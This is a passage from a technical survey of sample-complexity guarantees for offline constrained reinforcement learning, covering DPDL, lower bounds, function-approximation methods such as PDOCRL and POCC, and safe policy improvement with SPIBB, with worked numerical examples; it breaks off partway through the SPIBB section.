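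On the icy grid, the direct route earns 0.073 more reward than the detour and incurs 0.09 more cost, so the right penalty is 0.81 units of reward per unit of cost. While the penalty is below 0.81, the updates favour the direct route, which takes the cost over the budget and makes the penalty rise. Above 0.81, the updates favour the detour, and the penalty falls again. The solution is a mixture of the two routes, and the average over the whole process approaches the best mixture for the lowered budget.

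### The guarantee in numbers

With I constraints and A actions, some optimal policy uses at most N = min{SA, S+I} state-action pairs. If ψ is at least C* and not much larger, DPDL needs about

N·C* / (φ²(1−γ)⁴ε²)

records, ignoring constants and logarithms. With high probability, its policy then earns within order ε of the optimum and violates no constraint.

A problem with 100 states and one constraint has N = 101. With C* = 10, γ = 0.9, φ = 0.5 and ε = 1, the formula gives about 40 million records. The discounted reward is at most 10, so ε is a tenth of the maximum, the largest value for which the theorem holds. At γ = 0.99 the maximum is 100, so the same relative accuracy requires ε = 10. The horizon term then grows by a factor of 10,000 and the accuracy term shrinks by a factor of 100, so the number of records needed rises a hundredfold, to about 4 billion.

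Cutting the slack φ to 0.05 would also multiply the data requirement by 100. This is because, with little slack, lowering the budget slightly can reduce the reward a lot, so the right penalty weight on a constraint (its Lagrange multiplier) can be as high as 2/φ. Large weights amplify the noise in each update, and the variance of the updates to the visit frequencies grows with 1/φ².

The amount of data needed grows only in proportion to C*, whereas Chen, Zhang and Wen note that an earlier model-based method by Wu and colleagues may need data in proportion to its square. Even so, a large C* can outweigh every other factor. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* gives a C* of 10,000 as an example of a value that makes a guarantee vacuous however simple the environment is. In the example above, that value would require 40 billion records.

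These figures show how the data requirement scales, but they are far lower than the amounts the theorem requires. In Chen, Zhang and Wen's proof, the terms behind "within order ε" add up to about 11ε, of which the safety margin accounts for 10ε. With ε = 1, this bound on the policy's shortfall is larger than the largest possible discounted reward. The condition for estimating μ also has a constant factor of about 5 million, which would turn 40 million records into more than 200 trillion. Constants like these usually reflect a convenient proof more than the behaviour of the method, but they mean that nobody can use the theorem to certify a policy from a log of realistic size.

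### Why no method can do much better

Chen, Zhang and Wen also prove a lower bound, using a family of problems that no learner can tell apart with too few records. Each problem consists of many separate copies of a small constrained bandit. In a bandit, the learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. Here, every action leads to either a good state, with a reward of 1 per step, or a bad state, with a reward of −1 per step. The process stays in that state for about as long as the effective horizon, then returns for another decision.

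One action is neutral and leads to the good and bad states with equal probability. The others come in K pairs. In pair i, action b_i is slightly worse than neutral and reaches the good state with probability ½(1−ϖ/2), for some small ϖ. Action a_i reaches it with probability ½(1+ϖ) or ½(1−ϖ), but which of the two is not given to the learner. The constraints allow a_i to be chosen at most as often as b_i, and b_i at most one time in 4K.

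If a_i is the better kind, a policy should choose both actions as often as the constraints allow, because a_i gains twice what b_i loses. If a_i is the worse kind, the policy should choose neither. The constraints prevent the learner from using one good action all the time, so it has to sort almost all the pairs correctly, and the optimal policy spreads over many actions, each rare in the log.

The size of the bound follows from three estimates:

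- A log of m records contains about m(1−γ)/(N·C*) trials of each a_i. The factor 1−γ arises because the process spends most of its time between decisions.
- It takes about 1/ϖ² trials to tell the two kinds of a_i apart, so a difference ϖ below about √(N·C*/((1−γ)m)) stays hidden.
- Choosing wrongly loses up to about ϖ per step, or ϖ/(1−γ) in total.

Together they give a reward loss of order √(N·C*/((1−γ)³m)), so m must be at least of order N·C*/((1−γ)³ε²) for the loss to fall below ε. In the formal theorem, for every learner there is a problem on which it either loses this much expected reward or has an expected total violation of at least constant size. A method that satisfies its constraints, like DPDL, must therefore incur this reward loss on some problem.

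In the example with 100 states, the lower bound is about 1 million records, and DPDL needs 40 million. The extra power of the horizon accounts for a factor of ten in this gap, and 1/φ² accounts for a factor of four. Chen, Zhang and Wen treat φ as a constant and call the method optimal up to the horizon factor. The hard problems they construct can have a slack of constant size, so we can't infer from them how the difficulty grows as φ shrinks.

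### Zero violation is impossible without slack

Another construction shows why DPDL has to assume slack. It has a single constraint and no reward, so the learner's only task is to be safe. Each of about S states has two actions, one neutral and one slightly more likely to lead to a bad state. The budget equals the lowest achievable cost, so the only safe policy is the one that picks the neutral action in every state. The log contains both actions equally often, so copying the behaviour policy would break the budget.

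For any method and any number of records m, Chen, Zhang and Wen make the tilt too small to detect reliably from the log. The expected violation is then at least of order √(S·C*/((1−γ)³m)), up to a ceiling of 1/(1−γ). With 100 states, C* = 10, γ = 0.9 and 40 million records, the bound is about 0.16, again ignoring constants. It shrinks as m grows but stays above zero for any finite m.

Because m is fixed first and the tilt depends on it, the theorem rules out a guarantee of zero violation that holds in every environment after a preset number of records. In one fixed environment with a noticeable tilt, a large enough log would identify the safe actions.

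### When nobody knows the coverage

DPDL needs ψ to be at least C*, which depends on the unknown optimal policy. If ψ is set too low, the learned policy is at best comparable to the best safe policy within the caps, and the guarantee allows a safety violation as large as the reward lost because of the caps.

Chen, Zhang and Wen therefore add an adaptive version that tries successive values of ψ. After each run of DPDL, it uses fresh records to check whether the visits to each state balance and whether the costs stay close enough to the lowered budgets. If either check fails, ψ is almost certainly below C*, so the method doubles ψ and runs DPDL again. If both pass, the policy is safe with high probability, but the method still doubles ψ because a larger value might allow a better policy. It stops once two runs in a row have passed and the second policy's reward is barely higher than the first's.

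With C* = 10 and a first guess of 1, the method tries ψ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and at most 32. Each run needs data in proportion to its ψ, so the runs together need about six times as much data as a single run with the correct value, plus the records for testing. The order of the data requirement stays the same.

The method can stop too early if the reward grows slowly at first. The resulting error is limited because the remaining gain is at most about C*/ψ times the last gain. For example, stopping at ψ = 2 when C* is 10 makes the error about five times as large as intended, though the policy is still safe. The method won't stop too early if ε is small enough, but the threshold depends on the problem, and the user can't look it up.

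### When the data are one long run

Chen, Zhang and Wen also extend their guarantee from independent records to a single long run of the behaviour policy, in which each state depends on the one before. They assume the process settles into the same long-run distribution of states wherever it starts. The mixing time t_mix is the number of steps until the probability of any set of states differs from its long-run value by at most 0.25.

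The data requirement grows by a factor of t_mix². With a mixing time of 20 steps, the example requires 16 billion records instead of 40 million.

One factor of t_mix arises because 20 consecutive records of a slowly changing process contain roughly as much information as one independent record. The other comes from bias in DPDL's updates, since each record depends on earlier ones that have already shaped the current estimates. To control this bias, the proof compares each update with the one DPDL would have made using its estimates from a little over a mixing time earlier, which are almost independent of the current record. A user who knows a good upper bound on the mixing time can choose a smaller step size, which reduces the combined factor to t_mix and the requirement in the example to 800 million records.

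### Learners that may choose what to sample

An offline learner needs more data to make up for state-action pairs the old controller rarely tried. A learner with a simulator can sample any pair, so its data requirement does not depend on C*. For this case with a single constraint, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proves upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. If violations of up to ε are acceptable, a constrained problem needs no more data than an unconstrained one. Allowing no violations requires more data because of the safety margin.

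*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) gives corresponding rates for a learner that has to explore the environment, in episodes of H steps. Its method is optimistic rather than pessimistic. It adds a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions and subtracts a bonus from their cost, so that the learner tries them. When the final policy must not violate the constraint, the method plans with a lower cost budget to make up for the understated costs. This guarantee applies only to the final policy, so the learner may violate the constraint during training.

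The table converts all the results to slack per step, φ, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Setting | Violations up to ε allowed | No violations |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, one constraint (Vaswani and colleagues) | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | SA/(φ²(1−γ)³ε²) |
| Simulator, d constraints (Buckley and colleagues) | d·SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | d³·SA/(φ²(1−γ)³ε²) |
| Exploration, one constraint, counted in episodes (Liu, Li and Yang) | SA·H³/ε² | SA·H³/(φ²ε²) |
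| Fixed dataset, I constraints (Chen, Zhang and Wen) | no separate result | N·C*/(φ²(1−γ)⁴ε²) |

The extra factor of 1/φ² for ruling out violations also applies to some offline problems. A learner with a simulator could use it to generate a dataset that covers all state-action pairs evenly, so the lower bound for learners with a simulator holds for offline learners with such a dataset. Estimating the slack takes comparatively few samples. Vaswani and colleagues show that about SA/((1−γ)φ²) extra samples determine it to within a factor of two, which is 40,000 in the example if there are ten actions.

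Learning from a good log can be competitive with using a simulator. With ten actions, achieving zero violation in the example takes about 4 million simulator samples, compared with 40 million logged records for DPDL. The difference comes entirely from DPDL's extra horizon factor, because N·C* and SA are almost the same, at 1,010 and 1,000. With many more actions, learning from a nearly optimal controller's log would require less data than the simulator, because the log already concentrates on the state-action pairs that matter. But with a C* of 1,000, offline learning requires a thousand times as much data as the simulator.

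The number of constraints matters much more in the zero-violation setting. Going from one constraint to ten raises N from 101 to 110, but it multiplies Buckley and colleagues' zero-violation bound by 1,000. That growth probably isn't inherent in the problem, since they cite an earlier method by Bai and colleagues whose data requirement grows only in proportion to the number of constraints, though it includes one more power of the effective horizon.

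Two papers extend the simulator results. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) presents a method for large state spaces that achieves the same SA/((1−γ)³ε²) bound when the states can be counted. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers problems without discounting, where the long-run average per step matters. Its bounds replace the effective horizon with measures of how long the environment takes to settle and how much the starting state matters.

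For offline learning with constraints, the gap of a factor of 1/(1−γ) between DPDL and the lower bound still seems to be open. This factor is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Later offline work has focused on large state spaces. For example, Ko and colleagues prove a 1/ε² rate when the data cover one optimal policy, but their policy may violate the constraints slightly.

Earlier work gives some reason to think that the gap comes from DPDL and not from the problem. DPDL takes the idea of lowering the budgets from Bai and colleagues' method, which also updates its estimates from individual samples and had the same extra factor in the simulator setting. Vaswani and colleagues removed that factor by building an empirical model and solving that instead. The same change might work for a fixed dataset, where the empirical model has larger errors for rarely visited pairs, but no one appears to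 have proved it.

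## Bounds for large state spaces

DPDL's data requirement grows with the number of state-action pairs that the best policy uses, which is roughly the number of states. A robot that steers by camera almost never sees the same image twice, so nearly every visit count in its log is zero or one, which makes a count-based bound useless. Learners for such problems choose their estimates from a fixed family of functions, called the function class, and their error bounds depend on the size of this class instead of the number of states. These bounds require the assumption that the class contains the right functions.

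### The size of the class

Suppose a learner chooses among M candidate functions and judges each by an average over m records. The union bound multiplies the chance of a misleading average by M, and the resulting error bound is proportional to √(log(M/δ)/m). Increasing M from a million to a trillion therefore less than doubles the number of records needed for the same error bound.

A function with adjustable parameters gives infinitely many candidates, but candidates with nearly equal parameters have nearly equal averages, so a finite grid can represent them all. The logarithm of the grid's size is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Ten parameters add little to the amount of data the bound requires, but a neural network can have millions, and the bound then requires more data than most logs contain.

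### What the class has to contain

A learner most needs the function Q^π(s,a), the expected discounted total of reward or cost from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Realizability is the assumption that the function class contains Q^π. Le and colleagues rely on a stronger condition, Bellman completeness, which requires that a one-step update of any function in the class also be in the class. Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding functions to a class can break this condition, because their updates may fall outside the enlarged class.

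Foster and colleagues proved that realizability of value functions and good coverage are not enough on their own. Methods that drop completeness therefore usually add a second function class for density ratios. The density ratio of a policy π is w^π(s,a) = d^π(s,a)/d^D(s,a), and its maximum is the concentrability coefficient.

Density ratios let a learner use the log to check the predicted cost of a different policy. Take a candidate f for the cost function of π, and define its inconsistency at a state-action pair as

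f(s,a) − c(s,a) − γ·E[f(s′,π)],

where f(s′,π) is the average of f over π's actions in s′. The true Q^π has no inconsistency anywhere. For any other f, the average inconsistency over the pairs that π visits equals 1−γ times the error in π's predicted cost.

On the icy grid, suppose f puts the expected cost of a crossing at 0.05 instead of 0.1 and is consistent everywhere else. The direct route spends 9% of its discounted time on the crossing, so the average inconsistency is −0.0045. Dividing by 1−γ = 0.1 gives −0.045, the same error that the lucky log produced.

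If crossings make up only 1% of the log, each logged crossing needs a weight of 9 to reproduce this average. The right weights are unknown, but if the learner's second class contains w^π, the learner can search for an f whose weighted inconsistency is small for every w in that class.

### Why early methods needed data on every policy

In each round, Le and colleagues adjust the cost penalty λ and look for a policy with a high Lagrangian, J_r(π) + λ·(b − J_c(π)).

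Suppose the robot's log contains only detours, and the budget is so small that the detour is close to optimal. With λ at zero, the method first proposes the direct route across the ice. It then has to estimate the cost of that route from a log that contains no crossings.

Without a budget, a pessimistic learner could give the direct route a low score and drop it. Ko and colleagues explain that this doesn't carry over to constraints because the penalty update needs an accurate estimate of the violation. An estimate that is too low leaves the penalty too small, and one that is too high can make the method give up reward unnecessarily. Early analyses therefore assumed that the log covers every candidate policy. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Efficient*, object that a safety log would then have to include every hazardous situation any dangerous policy could reach.

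PDCA, the method of Hong and colleagues, keeps this coverage assumption but replaces completeness with realizability. In each round, it first shifts the policy towards actions that look good under earlier estimates of the Lagrangian. It then uses functions called critics to estimate the new policy's reward and cost, and adjusts the penalty based on the estimated violation. PDCA returns a mixture of the policies from these rounds, picking one at random at the start of each run.

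PDCA's data requirement grows as 1/ε² if the policy may violate the budget slightly. Running PDCA with a stricter budget removes the violation, and the data requirement still grows as 1/ε².

PDCA also uses a more lenient measure of coverage than the concentrability coefficient, taking the root mean square of the density ratio over the log instead of the maximum. If a policy spends 10% of its time on a state-action pair that makes up 0.1% of the log, the maximum is at least 100. The root mean square is only about 3.3 if the log covers all other pairs in proportion to how often the policy visits them.

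The requirements for the class of density ratios are less clear. Hong and colleagues assume only that it contains the ratio of an optimal policy. Ko and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the PDCA paper, list PDCA as needing the ratios of all policies. If the class lacks the optimal policy's ratio, PDCA still competes with any policy whose ratio the class contains, but the amount of data it needs then grows as 1/ε⁴.

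### Linear features and convex costs

Assuming that the environment is linear guarantees realizability. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) describes each state-action pair by k known features. Every transition probability, reward and cost is a weighted sum of these features, and the weights for the transitions are unknown. Every policy's value function is therefore also a weighted sum of the features, so a class with k parameters contains all the value functions.

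Their method searches over a policy's average feature vector, which has k entries however many states there are. It considers only vectors that it can build from the features in the log, with a weight of at most C* on each record. This keeps the new policy close to the data, much as the caps on visit frequencies do in DPDL. The log has to cover only one optimal policy, and the method needs about

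C*²·k³ / ((1−γ)²φ²ε²)

records, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here φ is again the slack per step. The error ε is on a scale where the largest possible discounted reward is 1, so ε = 0.1 means a tenth of the maximum.

With C* = 10, γ = 0.9, φ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the linear method needs 4 billion records for ten features and 32 billion for twenty. DPDL needed 40 million for the same accuracy in the example with 100 states. The two formulas have identical factors for horizon, slack and accuracy, so they differ only in C*²·k³ for the linear method and N·C* for DPDL. With ten features, the linear method needs less data only if the best policy uses more than 10,000 state-action pairs. DPDL's guarantee also rules out violations, whereas the linear method's guarantee allows violations of up to ε. Hong and Tewari can also rule out violations, but only if the log covers a second policy.

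An earlier method by Gabbianelli and colleagues, for linear problems without constraints, needed on the order of 1/ε⁴ records. It ran one loop inside another and used fresh records at every step of both. Hong and Tewari can reuse the same records throughout because they prove that the estimates hold for all relevant feature vectors and policies at once.

Zhang and colleagues study a different extension, in which the objective and the cost can be any convex functions of the visit frequencies. For example, a robot might have to imitate an expert as closely as possible while spending at most 1% of its time in certain states. A sum of per-step rewards can't express closeness to an expert, so value functions don't help. Their method, POCC, instead searches directly over density ratios.

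POCC requires the visits to each state to balance only approximately, and it raises the cost budget slightly during training, whereas a safety margin would lower it. This prevents sampling error from ruling out the true optimum. Both tolerances and the bound on the violation shrink as one over the square root of the number of records.

The constants in their theorem are explicit, so the required number of records can be calculated. Suppose the cost is linear, the density ratios are at most 10, each of the two function classes has a million members, and γ = 0.9. Keeping the violation below 0.1 per step with 92% confidence then requires about 2.4 billion records, even if the optimisation is perfect.

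The log again has to cover only one optimal policy, but POCC's second function class must also contain, for every density ratio in the first, a function that measures how far the visits are out of balance. The user must also know the behaviour policy, because POCC computes the new policy by multiplying the behaviour policy's action probabilities by the learned ratios.

### PDOCRL and coverage of one policy

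Ko and colleagues avoid both requirements with PDOCRL. Their method gives each combination of weights w, policy π, value function Q and penalty λ the score

(1−γ)·Q(s₀,π) + mean[ w(s,a)·(r − λc + γQ(s′,π) − Q(s,a)) ] + λ(1−γ)b,

where s₀ is the starting state and the mean runs over the log. PDOCRL looks for the w and π that maximise this score and the Q and λ that minimise it. A solution is a saddle point, where neither side can improve its result by changing its own choices.

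With exact averages, the score has a useful property. It equals 1−γ times the Lagrangian of π in two cases: if w is the density ratio of π, whatever Q is, and if Q is the true value function of π for the reward r − λc, whatever w is. Let (ŵ, π̂; Q̂, λ̂) be a saddle point, and let Q^π̂ be the reward value function of π̂. Then

(1−γ)J_r(π*) ≤ score(w*, π*; Q̂, λ̂) ≤ score(ŵ, π̂; Q^π̂, 0) = (1−γ)J_r(π̂).

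The first step holds because w* is the density ratio of π*, and π* stays within the budget. The second follows from the definition of a saddle point. The last uses the true value function of π̂. The density ratio of π̂ appears nowhere, so the log has to cover only π*, not π̂ or any of the intermediate policies. However, the class must contain the value functions of all candidate policies, because it must contain that of π̂ and nobody knows π̂ in advance.

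Bounding budget violations requires a separate argument. With slack φ per step, exceeding the budget by v per step can raise the reward by at most v/φ per step. PDOCRL allows a penalty of up to 1 + 1/φ per unit of violation, which is enough to outweigh the reward gained from any violation.

With a finite log, the averages are inexact. The policy may then fall short of the best reward by ε and exceed the budget by ε, both per step. Ignoring constants, the number of records needed is

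C*²·(1/φ + 1/(1−γ))²·log(I·|W|·|Π|·|Q|/δ) / ε²,

where I is the number of constraints and |W|, |Π| and |Q| are the sizes of the classes for density ratios, policies and value functions. With a million members in each class, one constraint, δ = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, this is about 63 million. The constants in the proof would raise the figure by a factor of at least several hundred.

The factor C*² probably comes from the proof, which uses Hoeffding's inequality with the largest possible weight, C*. The mean square of a policy's density ratio over the log is at most C* rather than C*², so a sharper inequality could use that. For countable states, DPDL's requirement is already proportional to C*.

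| Method | The log must cover | The function classes must contain | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | all policies | every one-step update of every member | – |
| PDCA (Hong and colleagues) | all candidate policies | value functions of all policies, density ratio of an optimal one | solving a hard min-max problem |
| Linear method (Hong and Tewari) | one optimal policy | automatic | linear environment with known features |
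| POCC (Zhang and colleagues) | one optimal policy | its density ratio, and a balance check for every ratio | behaviour policy |
| PDOCRL (Ko and colleagues) | one optimal policy | its density ratio, value functions of all policies | – |

All five requirements grow as 1/ε² when the assumptions hold. WSAC, a 2024 method by Wei and colleagues, also works with partial coverage, but it needs a reference policy and requires solving a min-max problem that is intractable in general.

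### False saddle points

Ko and colleagues construct an example that shows what can go wrong without PDOCRL's assumption about the value functions of all policies, even though the assumption looks excessive when the aim is to find only one good policy.

The example has five states and a discount factor of 0.5. From the start, moving left leads to state A, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Moving right leads to a junction. From there, moving left leads to state B, which gives a reward of 2 per step forever, and moving right leads to a dead end that gives no reward. Every policy satisfies the example's constraint.

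State A is worth 2 and state B is worth 4. The junction is therefore worth 2 under a policy that turns left there, and both first moves are worth 1. The good policy always moves left and earns 1, while the bad policy moves right twice and earns 0.

Suppose the class of visit frequencies contains only those of the good policy, and the class of value functions contains the optimal value function and its multiples. Although these classes fully describe the optimum, the bad policy still forms a saddle point with the good policy's visit frequencies.

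The optimal value function gives the first move to the right a value of 1, which holds if the policy then turns left at the junction. The good policy never visits the junction, so the weighted average doesn't reflect what the bad policy does there. Both policies score 0.5, and no multiple of the value function lowers the bad policy's score. If the class also contained the bad policy's own value function, which gives its first move a value of 0, the minimisation would select that function and the bad policy's score would drop to 0.

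The example uses exact averages, so a larger log would not help. A variant with random transitions causes the same problem for methods that search over visit frequencies and then compute a policy from them. In that variant, the selected policy earns 5/8 instead of 1. Earlier work on problems without constraints avoided false saddle points by adding a regularising term to the score, but this raised the data requirement to order 1/ε⁴ or worse.

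Whether PDOCRL needs the value functions of all policies is an open question. Some methods for unconstrained problems need only those of an optimal policy, but they must solve min-max problems for which no efficient general method exists.

### Losing a good policy during extraction

The second negative result concerns methods that first learn density ratios and then turn them into a policy. If the data distribution is unknown, practical methods such as COptiDICE carry out the second step by weighted imitation, which means choosing the policy π that maximises the sum of ŵ(s,a)·log π(a|s) over the logged state-action pairs, where ŵ is the learned ratio.

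Ko and colleagues test this step on a problem with a single decision. The robot starts in an idle state or a paying state with equal probability and chooses action 0 or action 1. Only action 1 in the paying state earns a reward, which is 1. The log contains all four state-action pairs with equal probability, so coverage is as good as possible. There are two candidate policies:

| Policy | Chance of action 0 in the idle state | Chance of action 1 in the paying state | Expected reward |
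|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/8 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Bad | 7/8 | 1/7 | 1/14 |

For a log of n records, the learned ratio in the idle state is 2 − 1/n for action 0 and 1/n for action 1. In the paying state, it is 0 for action 0 and 2 for action 1. Someone who knew the data distribution could turn this ratio into an optimal policy, because the resulting policy always selects action 1 in the paying state. Weighted imitation with exact averages also selects the good policy, but only by a margin of log 7/(2n).

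With a real log, each record of action 0 in the idle state favours the bad policy, and each record of action 1 in the paying state favours the good one by almost the same amount. Weighted imitation therefore picks the bad policy if the log contains even one more record of the first kind than of the second. The chance of this is at least a quarter for any log size. It rises with more data because ties become rarer, and reaches 49.7% with 10,000 records.

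Ko and colleagues base their conclusion that extraction is inherently fragile on quite a special example. Its learned ratio differs from the good policy's own density ratio. In the idle state, the learned ratio favours action 0 almost exclusively, while the good policy takes that action one time in eight. The learned ratio also changes with n so that the margin stays too small to detect. With the good policy's own ratio, a large log would almost always lead to the right choice. The result rules out a guarantee that covers every ratio good enough in principle, but it doesn't show that extraction usually fails.

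PDOCRL avoids the issue by optimising the policy directly. On eight simulated control tasks, it kept the average cost well below the limit, while a variant with a separate extraction step had an average cost of almost twice the limit.

### Limits on every step

A constraint on each step avoids the problem of intermediate policies. Amani and Yang (2021), in *Doubly Pessimistic Algorithms for Strictly Safe Off-Policy Optimization*, require that in every state, the expected cost of the next action is at most τ. On the icy grid with τ = 0.06, a robot in front of the ice could cross with probability at most 0.6. Whether a choice is allowed depends only on its immediate cost, so the learner doesn't need a penalty that it adjusts over time.

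The Safe-DPVI method works backwards from the last of H steps. In each state, it allows every mixture of actions whose cost is at most τ even at the high end of the cost's plausible range. It also allows the choice that a safe policy π₀, which the user must supply, would make. It then picks the allowed choice with the highest value, taking each value at the low end of its plausible range.

Let B(s,a) be the larger of the uncertainties about the cost and the value of a pair, and let τ₀ be the highest cost of π₀ in any state. With high probability, the learned policy is safe, and its suboptimality is at most

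α · E[ Σ B(s_h,a_h) ], where α = 2 + 2H/(τ − τ₀).

The sum runs over the H steps, and the expectation is over the runs of π* or π₀, whichever gives the larger value. The bound needs no coverage assumption because it uses the uncertainties for the particular log. If the log lacks the pairs that π* or π₀ visits, B is large and the bound is uninformative but still correct.

Without a constraint, the corresponding factor is 2. The additional term arises for the same reason that a safety margin lowers the reward. Here the learner may have to mix in π₀ with probability up to 2B/(τ − τ₀), which lowers the reward by at most H times that probability.

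For tasks with ten steps, τ = 0.1 and a known safe policy with zero safety cost, α is 202, so the bound is 101 times as large as without the constraint. Bringing it back down takes about 10,000 times as much data. Amani and Yang say their bounds nearly match those for unconstrained learning, apart from this factor. For linear environments, they show that the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of logged runs, but only if the logged data cover all feature directions well.

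### Slow rates and errors that remain

Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) analyse a neural method, LSPC, in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. LSPC first obtains a safe policy, π_s, by training a generative model to imitate the logged actions, with more weight on those that seem to lead to low costs. It then trains a second network to choose high-reward actions from those to which the generative model assigns high probability.

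Their bound depends on two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much two policies' action probabilities differ. If ε₁ limits the divergence of the final policy from π_s, and ε₂ that of π_s from the optimal policy, the suboptimality is at most

2R/(1−γ)² · (√(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2)),

where R is the largest reward per step. The same bound, with the largest cost per step in place of R, applies to the constraint violation.

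The number of records doesn't appear in this formula. Koirala and colleagues argue that more data brings the learned policy closer to the optimal one, and they analyze how the error falls as the dataset grows. The bound depends on the square roots of the divergences, so if the divergences shrink as one over the square root of the number of records, a common rate for quantities learned from averages, the bound shrinks only as one over the fourth root. Guaranteeing an error of at most ε then takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ records, so halving the guaranteed error takes sixteen times as much data and reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as much.

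This slow rate seems to be an artifact of the proof. The square roots come from Pinsker's inequality, which converts a divergence into a difference between probabilities. When a model with a fixed number of parameters can represent the true distribution, its divergence typically shrinks in proportion to 1/m, and the same formula then gives 1/ε². PDOCRL and the linear method also achieve 1/ε² under their own assumptions. No method can do better in general, because the lower bound for countable states also applies to large state spaces.

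A larger problem for LSPC's bound is that ε₂ need not shrink at all, because π_s is designed to keep cost low, while the optimal policy may use the whole budget. On the icy grid, the safest useful policy always takes the detour, which the optimal policy takes one time in three. The divergence between the two policies at the start is log 3, about 1.1. Even if the final policy equals π_s, the bound on its reward loss is 148, while the actual loss is 0.049.

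The 1/ε² guarantees have a similar weakness, because they assume that the function classes contain the required functions exactly. If the closest available value functions are off by up to e, the argument for PDOCRL still works provided that the learned weights average to one over the log, but the policy may lose up to 2e/(1−γ) more discounted reward. With γ = 0.9 and values between 0 and 10, an error of 0.1 in the value functions can reduce the discounted reward by 2, a fifth of the maximum, however large the log is.

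## Guarantees of doing no worse than the policy that collected the data

The guarantees so far compare a learned policy with the best policy that respects the budget, so the log has to cover that best policy. An operator with a working controller may settle for less: a new policy that is almost certainly no worse than the old one. This goal is called safe policy improvement. Given a log that a baseline policy π_b collected, an allowed loss ζ and a failure probability δ, the learner has to return a policy π with

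Pr( J_r(π) ≥ J_r(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Returning π_b itself always satisfies this, so the task is to find changes that the log supports well enough.

"Safe" refers only to reward here. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the guarantee says nothing about accidents unless the baseline is already safe. On the icy grid, suppose the old controller always takes the direct route, which earns 0.729 and has a cost of 0.09. No policy within the budget of 0.06 earns more than 0.705, so for any ζ below 0.024, a policy that does no worse than the old controller has to break the budget. A designer can give accidents a negative reward, but a large enough gain elsewhere can then make up for an accident. (Satija and colleagues instead require improvement on several objectives at once, including costs.)

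### How SPIBB works

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduced SPIBB, the best-known method. It requires the logged data, the baseline's action probabilities and a visit threshold N∧.

1. Count the visits to each state-action pair and build the empirical model.
2. Mark every pair with fewer than N∧ visits as rare.
3. Starting from the baseline, compute the value of each action in the empirical model under the current policy.
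4. In each state, give every rare action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it. Give all the remaining probability to the well-visited action with the highest value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate step 4 with a state that has four actions:

| Action | Visits | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
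| 1 | rare | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | enough | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | enough | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | rare | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

SPIBB leaves the probability of action 4 at 0.2 because a few lucky records could explain why it looks best. It also keeps the baseline probability of action 1, which looks worst. The variant in the last column may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. The estimated value of the state rises from 2.6 under the baseline to 3.0 under SPIBB and 3.2 under the variant.

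The variant has no proven guarantee, yet in most of the experiments it was safer and performed better than SPIBB. A sensible baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so an action that is rare in its log is often a bad one. When the baseline chose actions at random, the variant lost this advantage and did slightly worse than SPIBB.

### Where the visit threshold enters the bound

Let V be the largest possible absolute value of the discounted reward, and let G be the predicted gain, Ĵ_r(π) − Ĵ_r(π_b). With probability at least 1−δ, the policy that SPIBB returns loses at most

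ζ = (4V/(1−γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · log(2·S·A·2^S/δ) ) − G

compared with the baseline. The square root is the L1 error of a pair with N∧ visits, as in the derivation from transition counts, with an extra 2 in the logarithm. A version of the simulation lemma multiplies it by 2V/(1−γ) to bound the value error of one policy. Comparing two policies doubles this. Laroche and colleagues suspect that their lemma is too large by a factor of two, which would cut the required visits to a quarter.

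The rare pairs don't appear in the bound, although the new policy still visits them. The proof justifies this by treating each well-visited action, together with any rare actions the robot takes before its next well-visited one, as a single compound move. The baseline and the new policy carry out each compound move in the same way and differ only in which ones they start. Because the baseline collected the log, the log contains at least N∧ examples of each compound move that the new policy can choose.

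"Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret" (2016) gave a similar bound, but it depended on the state-action pair that appears least often in the data. In all the experiments of Laroche and colleagues, the L1 error bound for that pair would have been 2, the largest possible value, so the guarantee would have been uninformative. SPIBB's bound depends instead on N∧, a minimum count that the user chooses.

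At a fixed threshold, more data moves more pairs over the threshold but doesn't shrink the error term. This gives the planner more freedom and tends to raise G. If G exceeds the error term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement. A user with a larger log can also raise the threshold, which shrinks the error term but returns some pairs to the baseline. An infinite threshold reproduces the baseline, and a threshold of zero gives ordinary planning in the empirical model.

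### Millions of visits per pair

Setting G to zero, the threshold for a chosen ζ is

N∧ = 32V² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) · log(2·S·A·2^S/δ).

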